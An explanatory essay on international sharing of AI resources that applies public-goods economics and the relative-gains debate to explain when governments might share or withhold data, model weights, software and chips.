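# Sharing AI Resources That Can Be Copied: Training Data, Model Weights and Deployment Software

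## What is shared when the benefits of AI are shared

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic or wider social benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers very different acts. A government may pay for computer chips in a poorer country, a company may put a finished AI model online for anyone to download, and a fund may pay out part of the industry's profits. The government cannot use the chips it has given away, but the company still has its model however many people download it. This difference is the basis for the hopeful claim that governments will agree more readily to share data, models and software than to share chips.

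### How an AI service is made and run

General-purpose AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, from summarising a text to writing computer code. Programmers build them with deep learning, a method in which a program finds patterns in examples, rather than by writing out the rules for each task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the method for policymakers.

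A developer starts with training data: the text, images, speech and other records from which a model learns. At the start of 2025, some of the largest known collections held more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which Dennis and colleagues equate with about 128 million books. The developer feeds the data through a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In training, a language model predicts the next token. When the prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes a great deal of compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. When training ends, the developer has a file of numbers, the model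 weights, which contains everything the model has learned.

Training uses data and compute to produce a model's weights, but getting answers from those weights takes deployment software and more compute. Deployment software means the programs that load, run, serve and monitor a model, together with the applications built on it. The software turns a user's question into tokens, and the chips use the weights to calculate a reply one token at a time. Engineers call this step inference, and every reply uses chip time. An ordinary code library costs very little to host, while anyone who serves a large model to many users needs continuous access to chips and systems for managing them, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025).

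Building a leading AI system costs far more than copying one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates for compute alone of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have since overtaken both. Once the weights exist, another copy costs about as much as any other large download.

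In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (here, the same as weights). At two bytes per weight, the larger model is a file of about 140 gigabytes. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Apertus 1.5*. They continued training on images and sound as well as text, and they publish nearly everything behind the model: the weights, the training code, the scripts that prepare the data, and the intermediate versions of the models. Every training dataset is also open to download. Most developers who publish anything release only an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and keep the data and code to themselves. Xu and colleagues concede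 that fully open models are still less capable than these open-weight models.

Alps, the Nvidia-based supercomputer on which the team trained the models, is the one ingredient that nobody can download. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), by engineers from the supercomputing centre, the two universities, Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, describes how they had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the connections between machines before a long training run would work reliably. A university in another country could download every published Apertus file and still be unable to repeat the training.

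### Three routes and three motives

Dennis and colleagues sort proposals for benefit sharing by the stage of the AI business at which something changes hands.

- **Development resources.** These are compute, technical talent, data, and information about training algorithms and procedures. The Aya project of the company Cohere is an example: it collected data from dozens of underrepresented languages and made the result public for others to train on.
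- **Access to finished systems.** People can reach a model through an application, through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to a model on the developer's machines, or by downloading the weights. Governments can subsidise any of these. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million of financing so that other countries could buy access to American AI, roughly a tenth of the compute bill for GPT-4.
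- **Financial proceeds.** The best-known scheme is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise, before it has earned any such sum, to donate a meaningful part of its profits above a very high threshold, for instance a noticeable fraction of world economic output.

The political claim about copying concerns training data, model weights, software and training know-how, all of which the giver keeps after sharing them. Chips, cloud computing (rented time on chips in somebody else's data centre) and money are different, because whatever one party receives another has given up. A single route in this scheme can include both kinds. Development resources, for example, include open datasets and also a pool of chips that several states fund together, on the model of the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Access also includes both, since downloaded weights run on the user's own chips,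 while every request through an API uses the provider's. Technical talent fits neither kind well, because an engineer can work in only one place at a time but can teach what she knows to many people.

Each of these items also depends on others. Dennis and colleagues point out that data and algorithms are of limited value to a country without the compute and skilled people to train a model with them. They add that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, which people need to use even a free model.

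People who call for benefit sharing want it for at least one of three reasons. The most familiar is economic growth and development. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Subsidies or cheaper models could bring the economic gains of AI to these countries sooner than the market would, though Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the market may deliver much of the gains without intervention.

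Others care more about technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests without undue outside control. AI development is concentrated in a few rich countries and China, and a state that depends on foreign systems for its public services gives the owners of those systems power over it. Some kinds of sharing would increase that power. For example, a provider might require the recipient to use only the provider's cloud services, or withdraw support that the recipient had planned around.

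The geopolitical motive for sharing applies mostly to states that already lead in AI. They can offer access in return for adherence to safety standards, or use it to win partners and markets away from a rival. Sharing might also ease a race to build more powerful systems, because a state that is sure of some of the gains has less reason to take risks to come first. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that some models of competition predict the opposite, because giving technology to a lagging state narrows the gap and may draw that state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

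These motives favour sharing different resources. A government that wants independence gains little from a cheap subscription that the supplier can cancel, so it wants data, weights and know-how that it can keep. Money gives recipients the most flexibility, but Clare, Manning and Dennis doubt that it would address concerns about self-determination (*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the longer report). A leading state that wants influence has reason to prefer sharing cloud computing, which it can grant, adjust or withdraw as its relations with the recipient change. Weights are cheap to share because they can be copied, but for the same reason the state can't take them back after release, so they give it little leverage.

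Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) define benefit sharing differently in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains under safe conditions. They make preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars, alongside redistribution and technology transfer, so refusing to release a dangerous model can be part of benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues treat the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of five challenges that any sharing scheme faces. Their definition has the advantage of leaving open whether a given act of sharing is fair or wise.

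In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to the term, arguing that "sharing" may reproduce dependency and that "benefits" leaves out the extraction that produced the profits. If they are right, rich countries that appear to be giving poor ones a gift are partly repaying a debt, and it becomes important to know what they owe.

### Why anyone might be owed a share

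*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the fullest recent answer, and it opens with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and infants elsewhere died in births that the forceps might have made safe. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let every other manufacturer use the patent for free. In both cases, the thing kept secret or shared was a design, which others could use without taking it from the inventor.

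Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, by which they mean those that transform many parts of life and can create enormous value. They call this the Central Claim and support it with five arguments. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have a duty to share these benefits.

The argument from human rights begins with the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". If a technology is necessary for securing health, food or education, or is the best feasible way to secure them, people who lack these things have a claim to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this claim ends once basic needs are met.

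The argument from beneficence has no such limit. If people can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. Critics reply that building advanced AI is expensive, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible gain. Their answer is more convincing for another copy of a finished model than for another shipment of chips, although a developer who gives copies away may lose sales.

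A further argument is based on the circumstances of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where they are born, so this difference is unfair, and luckier people have some responsibility to reduce it. Technology is an unusually effective way to do so. The argument from global economic institutions concerns the rules of trade and finance. These rules bind people who never agreed to them and profoundly shape their lives, so principles of justice apply to them. The present rules fall far short of any such principles, so those who profit from them or have the power to help share a duty to correct the injustice.

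The remaining argument, from the "global tree of knowledge", has most to do with how AI is made. Its premise is that every invention draws on ideas, data and methods that people have built up over millennia. Einstein's work depended on Newton's, and modern computing applies the symbolic logic of Leibniz and Boole. Schools, laboratories, markets and infrastructure continue to produce new knowledge. No firm or nation could have created this system, or the knowledge it builds on, alone.

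Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people who draw on the historical stock of knowledge have a duty to add to it. They see science as a practice that spans generations and serves a common purpose, and this duty as the norm that holds it together, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism. At a minimum, people should share their ideas. If an idea could also do serious harm, developers may have to restrict it and contribute useful tools and services instead. Even when publication is safe, it may not be enough, and a fuller contribution would put some of the proceeds into the education and health of the people who will carry science on.

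The living system supports a different kind of claim, based on fair reciprocity. A modern AI system depends on an educated workforce, public research, data from the open internet, power grids and world trade. Rare-earth miners contribute to it, as do teachers and the taxpayers who fund the roads. Everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and it is far from clear that wages and taxes already provide a fair return.

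Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, held that people do not owe payment for a public good merely because they receive it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers not only receive public knowledge but gather it on an industrial scale and make commercial products from it. They also address the objection that developers never chose to join a worldwide scientific enterprise. They argue that lack of consent counts against forcing people to pay, but much less against the claim that they should pay out of fairness.

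They concede more on whether everyone is really a contributor. The Central Claim also covers fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the argument may not apply to all of them unless humankind owns in common some of the natural resources that go into the technology. They reply that because nobody can trace who contributed what, the best way to give contributors what they are owed is to make sure that benefits reach everyone. That is a sensible way to compensate contributors who cannot be identified, but it does not establish that everyone is a contributor.

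The five arguments are not meant to settle how the benefits should be shared. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their claim largely "mechanism agnostic" because free technology, subsidised access, ordinary markets and redistributed profits could all satisfy it, and they offer no detailed roadmap for choosing among these. Someone who accepts all five arguments therefore has no reason yet to prefer sharing datasets to sharing money. Moral claims also don't move governments by themselves, and Wiaterek and Snoeij think that global justice barely influences decisions on AI. But a government that accepts no moral obligation to share might still give away something it can also keep, which raises the question of whether states can agree more easily to share data, weights, software and know-how because these are easy to copy.

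## Which AI resources can be used by many at once

In economics, a good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a computer chip, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at the same time without loss, as with a file of model weights. Paul Samuelson brought non-rival goods into modern economics in a 1954 article, using the term "collective consumption good". He wrote that each person's consumption of such a good leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of ...". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes this definition and illustrates the difference with a grain of rice and Bruckner's Ninth Symphony. If Bob eats the grain, Sally cannot have it, but his enjoyment of the symphony takes nothing from hers.

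Excludability is a separate property, which Richard Musgrave added to the theory in 1959. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats rivalry as purely technological, while excludability depends on both technology and the law. Computer code is nonrival but can be excludable. Copying it takes nothing from its owner, but encryption or a legal ban on copying can keep others from using it.

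Excludability, or how easily people can be kept from using a good, can change while the good stays the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radio stations once had no easy way to stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology has given them one. A government can open or close access to a dataset by changing a rule, but no rule will let two countries each use a chip's full capacity at the same time.

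### Dividing a stock and copying it

The economist James Buchanan put the difference into algebra in *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, a chapter hosted by Econlib. Let X be the total stock of a good and x₁, x₂, … xₙ the amounts that n users have. Allowing for the possibility that some of the stock stays idle, the constraints are:

- for a rival good, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ X (the users' amounts together cannot exceed the stock);
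- for a non-rival good, xᵢ ≤ X for every user i (each user can have the whole stock, whatever the others have).

If 100 countries share 1,000 chips, a country that gets 50 leaves 950 for the other 99. If they share the 15 trillion tokens of text used to train the Swiss model Apertus, each country can train on all 15 trillion. Buchanan concludes that the problem of distribution "wholly disappears" for a purely public good, but he first assumes that the good arrives from outside at no cost. He then drops this assumption, because somebody still has to decide how much to produce and find the money. Countries that share a dataset don't have to divide it, but they may still disagree about who pays for it.

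Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a chip in a locked data centre | Club good: the weights of a model that a company keeps on its own machines |
| **Hard to exclude** | Common-pool good: the capacity of a public website that any program can visit | Public good: the weights of a model that anyone may download |

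The textbook example of a club good is a film in a cinema, which many people can watch together once they have paid to get in. A post on the blog Data Leverage Short Posts classes the weights of the leading companies' models as a "privately managed club good", which could end up either fully enclosed or fully public. Fish stocks are the usual example of a common-pool good, and *Reformulating the Commons* lists computer-processing units next to water and timber among the things people draw from such pools. Processing time is a common-pool good only where it is hard to keep users off the machine, and a password is enough to make it a private good.

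### The cost of the first copy

Non-rivalry changes the cost of serving one more user. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 disks a year. To make 200,000, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If output is Q(A, X), where A is the non-rival inputs and X the rival ones, then Q(A, 2X) = 2Q(A, X), so doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output. If the firm also spends twice as long on the design, its disks are better, and in Romer's example their total storage capacity triples.

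Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, extend this reasoning to data, which they call "infinitely usable". They define information as everything a string of ones and zeros can fully represent, and divide it into ideas and data. An idea is a set of instructions for making something. Data is all other information, such as driving records or labelled photographs, and may help to produce ideas. In their self-driving car example, the sensor readings are data and the trained driving program is an idea. By the same test, a language model's training text is data, while its weights and deployment software are ideas.

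Jones and Tonetti use software that diagnoses skin cancer to illustrate the gain from sharing data. Each hospital could train a program on its own patients' images, or competing developers could all train on images from all the hospitals. If ten hospitals hold 100,000 images each, pooling gives every hospital a million, and none loses any of its own. Jones and Tonetti show that firms may hoard such data anyway, because selling it could help a competitor displace them. Their finding that hoarding can cause large losses comes from numerical examples in a theoretical model, which show that such losses are possible but do not measure them in any real market.

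The cost of a copyable good has two parts. Let F be the first-copy cost, which the producer pays once, and c the cost of each further copy. With n users the total cost is F + nc, and the average cost per user is F/n + c. Take a model that costs $100 million to build and $90 to copy:

| Users | Average cost per user |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000,090 |
| 10 | $10,000,090 |
| 100 | $1,000,090 |
| 10,000 | $10,090 |

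As users are added, the average cost falls towards $90. Chips also have a first-copy cost, since designing one is expensive. But every further chip has to be manufactured, so the average cost of a chip cannot fall below the cost of making one more.

The formula also explains why suppliers restrict access to so many copyable goods. A developer who charged only $90 a copy would recover none of the $100 million. Romer shows that an industry with costs of this kind cannot survive if competition pushes prices down to the cost of producing one more unit. Firms have to charge more than that, which they can do only if they can exclude people who don't pay. Otherwise, someone else has to pay for the first copy, as public institutions in Switzerland did for Apertus.

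### A terabyte for a hundred countries

A model with about 1 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Large cloud companies commonly list a price of around nine cents for each gigabyte that leaves their data centres, so sending one copy costs about $90 and sending a copy to each of 100 countries costs about $9,000.

To run the model, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. One Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of this memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and a little over 100 gigabytes of working space. Quotes for such a server vary widely, and $350,000 is a reasonable round figure. At that price, one server for each of the 100 countries costs $35 million, almost 3,900 times as much as the 100 copies of the file. Even at a tenth of that price, the servers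 would cost several hundred times as much as the copies. A national service would need many servers, as well as electricity and engineers.

Romer treats non-rivalry as an idealisation. A file always sits on some physical disk, but it still counts as non-rival because replicating a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it. Here the costs are $90 and $100 million, a ratio of about one to a million.

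### Cases that are harder to class

**Access through a company's interface.** When people use a model through an API, the weights are still non-rival but the service is not, because computing capacity used for one country's requests is unavailable for another's. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models "quasi-public goods" and write that they can serve millions of people at once at close to no extra cost. This is nearly right when servers have spare capacity, because providers process many requests together and one more adds little cost. The claim fails when servers are full, because providers then have to limit requests, make people wait or buy more chips.

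Zhang and Zhang allow for this with a congestion point. Their theoretical measure of non-rivalry is q/(q + Q), where q is the capacity at which crowding begins and Q is the number of users, so a service whose users just fill its capacity scores one half. For real models, they use API request limits as a proxy for q and the number of users or downloads as a proxy for Q. Meta's Llama scores 1.00 and Alibaba's Qwen 0.30. But people can download and run both models themselves, so the weights are equally non-rival by Samuelson's definition. The scores therefore seem to describe how crowded a service is, which is useful to know but is not a property of the weights. A government that offers another country free API access is giving away time on its own or a company's chips, which is a rival good.

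**A secret test set** is a collection of questions with known answers that evaluators use to measure what a model can do. Any number of evaluators can use copies of it at once, but it works only on models that have not learned the answers. If a developer trains on the test set, it no longer measures what that developer's model can do. If the answers then spread across the web, other developers may collect them by accident, and the test slowly stops working for everyone. The owner can avoid this by keeping the file private and running the test on other people's models, but that takes the owner's staff and chip time.

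**A dataset under an exclusive licence.** If a publisher sells one AI company the sole right to train on its archive, only the contract stops other companies from using it too. Training does not use up the archive, so when the licence ends the publisher could license it to fifty companies the next day. Jones and Tonetti point out that a promise of exclusivity is hard to keep because data, unlike an apple that has been eaten, can be sold again to the next firm. In *Consumers Should Own Their Data*, they argue that exclusivity also harms society by holding back the competition that drives innovation. A government that wants to share such a dataset has to buy or change the right, which may be expensive, but it does not have to produce any more data.

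**Skilled staff.** Skill is rival because a person can work in only one place at a time. It is also costly to pass on. Romer gives the example of teaching people to add, where training a second person costs as much as training the first. In the cost formula, c is therefore large, and teaching 1,000 engineers costs roughly 1,000 times as much as teaching one. However, the software, mathematical results and blueprints that skilled people produce can be shared with everyone, even after their authors die. An experienced engineer who joins a foreign laboratory for a year cannot work elsewhere during that time, but many laboratories can use the manual she writes there. Knowledge she has not managed to write down is available only where she is, so publishing a training recipe may help a country less than the recipe's length suggests.

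### Resources that wear out around the edges

Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts how the economist Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that most of what governments provide fits neither of Samuelson's two kinds of good. Highways, hospitals and libraries can serve many people, but each user gets better service if others stay away. Samuelson replied that he had meant his model as an extreme case and that many real examples are a blend. A lighthouse is non-rival until the sea around it becomes crowded, and a server that hosts a free dataset is non-rival until too many people download from it at once.

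Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, apply the study of shared pastures and fisheries to information. They distinguish an idea, which is the content itself, from an artifact that records it, such as a book or a file, and a facility that stores and delivers artifacts, such as a library or a data centre. The content is non-rival, but the facility has limited room and staff. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Hess and Ostrom's later work to make the same point about AI. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but people have to host, document and correct it, track where its contents came from and defend its licence, and time spent on one dataset is not available for others.

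Hosting costs rise with every download, so they belong in c. Correcting and documenting a dataset costs about the same whether ten countries use it or a hundred, so it works like a first-copy cost that recurs every year. Members of a data pool may argue over whose budget and staff should cover upkeep, but they still don't have to divide the data.

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from its sites had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from crawlers, automated programs that collect web content, which were gathering openly licensed images for AI models. Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, because the Foundation keeps copies of popular articles in data centres close to readers, where they are cheap to deliver.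 Human readers tend to want these articles, while crawlers also request obscure ones, which the Foundation has to fetch from its core data centres at greater cost.

The Foundation's capacity had already run short once. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that network traffic doubled. Although the video could be copied without limit, some of the Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

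Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison between shared knowledge and shared pastures but insists that the two are also fundamentally different. The Wikimedia case supports him, because too many crawlers slow a website down but leave every article intact, whereas overfishing can permanently destroy a fish stock. More capacity solves the problem of an overloaded website. Copying also solves it, though it can't relieve a shortage of chips, because others can pass on a single bulk copy of the site's content and each new host takes some of the load off the original one.

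The classification below covers each resource but not the equipment people need to use it. Opening a resource to everyone changes the entry in the last column but not the one in the middle. A government can therefore decide to turn a club good into a public good, but a chip remains rival whoever owns it.

| Resource | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing time | Yes | Yes |
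| Training data that the holder keeps or licenses | No | Yes |
| Published training data | No | Hardly, though a licence may forbid some uses |
| Weights of a closed model | No | Yes, unless they leak |
| Weights of an open-weight model | No | No, once people have downloaded them |
| Deployment software | No | Yes if proprietary, hardly if open-source |
| Written training methods | No | Only until someone publishes them |
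| Access through an API | Yes, once the chips are busy | Yes |
| Secret test set | Not between evaluators, but training on it spoils it | Yes, while it stays secret |
| Skilled staff | Yes | Yes, though they can change employer |
| Hosting of public data | Yes, when traffic is heavy | Hard while the site is open to all |
| Curators' working time | Yes | Yes |

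## Why a resource that can be copied may still be worth withholding

Sharing a non-rival resource can still harm whoever shares it. A resource is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, but the interests of the people using it may still conflict. In a zero-sum situation, one side's gain is the other side's equal loss. A chess player who gives her opponent a copy of her notes on an opening keeps the notes but loses the chance to surprise him. Because only one of them can win, whatever improves his chances worsens hers.

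The owner of an AI model can be in the same position. If a competitor gets a copy of a company's weights, it can sell the same service without having paid the first-copy cost, and the company may lose customers or have to cut its prices. If a military rival copies a government's best model for finding software flaws, the government can still use the model as before, but it loses the advantage of being the only one to have it.

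Trade in rival goods need not be zero-sum. A farmer who sells a sack of rice no longer has it, but he prefers the money and the buyer prefers the rice. A government deciding whether to share something therefore has to know how much the recipient's gain would harm its own interests, as well as whether sharing uses up the original.

### When a rival's gain matters

Political scientists argued about this cost in the 1980s and 1990s. They distinguished absolute gains, the direct benefits a state receives from cooperating, from relative gains, which are how much it gains compared with other states. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) points out that all parties to an agreement can enjoy absolute gains, whereas a state can make relative gains only if another state loses ground to it.

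Both sides in the debate started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could make them keep their promises. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions can help states cooperate anyway. Joseph Grieco, a realist, replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. He argued that because a partner may later become an enemy, states behave as "defensive positionalists", whose first aim is to stop others from improving their relative position. Such a state will turn down an agreement that offers it large absolute gains if it expects its partners to gain more.

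Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is a state's utility, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. He thought that k is always above zero, even between allies. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a deal that gives one state 25 units and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts, although under Grieco's verbal rule it should refuse because its partner gains more. If k is 0.8, its utility is −3 and it refuses. Lieshout considered this mismatch a flaw in the formula, but the formula is better than the rule for predicting behaviour because it accounts for the size of the gap and how much the state cares about it.

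Lieshout also objected that Grieco left out the status quo. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, and still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Likewise, a recipient's gain from a shared AI resource has to be measured against what it could get elsewhere. If a country can already download a good model from one supplier, it gains very little from a similar model from another.

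Grieco treats states' concern about a partner's gain as part of what they want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes it instead to the constraints they face. In his game-theoretic model, whether relative gains matter depends on how much states would lose by using force. If a stronger neighbour would lose little enough to consider an attack, a state has to worry about any gain that the neighbour could turn into arms, and cooperation breaks down. If the losses would be too great for fighting to be worthwhile, nobody can use the larger gain against the state that got less, and both can accept the deal. Belgium, for example, can share a dataset with the Netherlands without worrying that it will be used to prepare an invasion.

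*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a teacher of international relations, draws on this and on a later article by Powell to argue that the debate confuses effects with causes. A state's concern for relative gains depends on how secure it is, so a theory has to explain that concern instead of assuming it. If so, a general rule about whether states mind their partners' gains helps little, and the threat has to be examined for each pair of states and each resource.

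This threat can matter even when war is unlikely. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms affect how they settle disputes even when neither attacks. They can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only as far as what Fearon calls the "war constraint" allows. A government might therefore refuse to share a militarily useful model with a rival it never expects to fight, because the rival would then demand more in a dispute over a border or a sea route.

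Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less among several. Suppose that A gains 3 units from a deal and B gains 5, while eight other states stay outside. A falls 2 units behind B but gains 3 on each of the other eight. If A refuses, B may make the deal with one of them, and A falls behind both.

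Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replied that states care about gains as a percentage of their existing capabilities. A gain of 3 units adds 3% for a state that has 100 and 30% for a state that has 10. He also noted that the number of states usually grows because one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. On these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions. Snidal himself allowed that they may shape cooperation when a few states are the most central. That exception matters for AI because the United States and China are far ahead of most other countries. A decision on the most capable models comes close to the two-state case, whereas an open dataset of crop diseases involves dozens of governments that have no reason to fear one another.

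### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. A state that considers giving a resource away, without payment, weighs five things:

- **s**, its side benefit from sharing, such as goodwill, new markets or corrections sent in by users;
- **v**, the value of the use it gives up;
- **c**, the cost of the transfer;
- **b**, the recipient's gain;
- **r**, the weight it puts on each unit of that gain.

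The giver shares if s − v − c − r × b is above zero, where b is the recipient's gain and r is how much each unit of that gain hurts the giver. If r is 0, the giver does not mind what the recipient gains. If r is 1, each unit the recipient gains hurts the giver as much as losing a unit of its own. Fear of a stronger enemy can raise r, and so can ordinary competition, because a recipient who uses the resource to win the giver's customers gains partly at the giver's expense. Between friends r may be negative, since the giver is glad of the recipient's gain.

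Let s = 3, c = 0.1 and b = 10. For a file, v = 0, so the state shares if 2.9 − 10r is positive, which requires r < 0.29. For a chip that the state was using, let v = 8. The result is then −5.1 − 10r, which is negative even if the state has no objection to the recipient's gain (r = 0).

| Weight on the recipient's gain (r) | Giver's result: file | Giver's result: chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | −5.1 |
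| 0.1 | 1.9 | −6.1 |
| 0.29 | 0 | −8.0 |
| 0.5 | −2.1 | −10.1 |
| 1 | −7.1 | −15.1 |

Copying improves the giver's result by 8 in every row because it removes v, but it leaves r × b unchanged. When r is above 0.29, the state withholds both the file and the chip. When r is below −0.51, meaning the state counts more than about half of a friend's gain as its own, it gives away both. Copying therefore changes the decision only when r is between these two values.

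The result translates into Grieco's formula. If V is the giver's own net gain, s − v − c, his condition V − k(b − V) > 0 becomes V − [k/(1 + k)] × b > 0, so r equals k/(1 + k). A weight of 0.29 corresponds to a sensitivity k of about 0.41. A state would therefore withhold a free file even if it weighted the gap in gains, b − V, only about two-fifths as heavily as its own gain.

The limit on r also depends on how useful the resource is to the recipient. With the other numbers unchanged, the giver shares if r is below 2.9/b. If the recipient gains only 2 units, the limit is 1.45, so the giver would share the file even with a bitter rival. If the recipient gains 100, the limit is 0.029. Rivals can therefore most easily share the resources that help the recipient least, unless s grows along with b.

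Sharing can also be non-zero-sum and still leave the giver worse off. At r = 0.5 the recipient gains 10 and the giver loses 2.1, for a combined gain of 7.9. The giver still refuses to share unless the recipient offers something in return.

One thing the recipient could offer is a file of its own. Suppose that two states hold equally useful datasets and that each has the same s, c, b and r. At r = 0 each does better by sharing whatever the other does, since it gets 12.9 and not 10 if the other shares, and 2.9 and not 0 if the other withholds. At r = 0.5 the results for each state change:

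| | The other state shares | The other state withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 7.9 | −2.1 |
| **Withholds** | 10 | 0 |

Each state is now better off withholding, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual sharing (7.9 each) to mutual withholding (0 each). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal found the same effect with two states, where concern for relative gains helps justify treating international politics as a prisoner's dilemma.

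The two states may escape this dilemma by repeating the exchange, because each can stop sharing if the other does. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives a standard version in which each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, or 3 and 15 over three rounds. Players who know which round is last have a reason to defect in it, and therefore in the earlier rounds too, so the threat works best when nobody knows how long the exchange will go on. The post adds that, more seriously, there is no next round if one side can eliminate the other. Two countries can swap hospital data every year on these terms, but not a model that might decide a war between them.

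Supporters of open AI often dispute the size of s. In TechRadar's *AI belongs to humanity, not superpowers*, a co-founder of the AI company Sentient argues that treating AI as a zero-sum national competition is self-defeating, because open models improve through bug reports and adaptations from developers worldwide. To support his wider case for openness, he writes that immigrants founded or co-founded 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups and that international researchers contribute to 76% of patents at top American universities. Those figures are a reason to welcome engineers, who are a rival resource, but they have little bearing on whether to publish weights. Improvements to a public model also reach the rival that downloads it, so they raise b along with s.

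### What the giver loses, resource by resource

Suppose a culture ministry publishes 1,000 hours of recorded speech in a language that commercial voice assistants don't support. It may lose a licence fee, though probably a small one, since companies have shown little interest in the language. Its citizens may get voice products that work in their language. But a foreign intelligence service could also use the recordings to build a system that transcribes intercepted calls, so a government at odds with its neighbours may be more reluctant to publish them.

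Weather forecasts depend on observations from beyond a country's borders, and a country that shares its own measurements can reasonably expect others to share theirs. The side benefit is large, and r is usually close to zero. In the Second World War, however, the belligerents kept weather reports secret because bomber crews could use them. The data had not changed, but the threat of force had raised r, as one would expect from Powell's argument. For patient records, the more likely loss is commercial, because a foreign firm may develop a diagnostic program before a domestic one does. Sharing these records also puts patients' privacy at risk, which the giver's calculation includes only if the government chooses to count it.

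**Last year's open weights.** A developer that has already published a model gives up nothing by sharing another copy. Anyone can download the file, so b is close to zero and the weight on a rival's gain hardly matters. A country that receives such a model as a gift benefits mainly from what comes with it, such as staff who know how to run it.

**Unreleased frontier weights.** Here b is largest, and the reasons to mind it are strongest. The developer could lose the sales that were meant to cover the cost of making the first copy, and its government could lose a military edge to a rival state. Their interests don't always match, because a company may gain customers from a release that weakens the whole country's security. Between close allies r may be low enough for sharing, although the company would still want payment, and the allies would have to keep the file from leaking.

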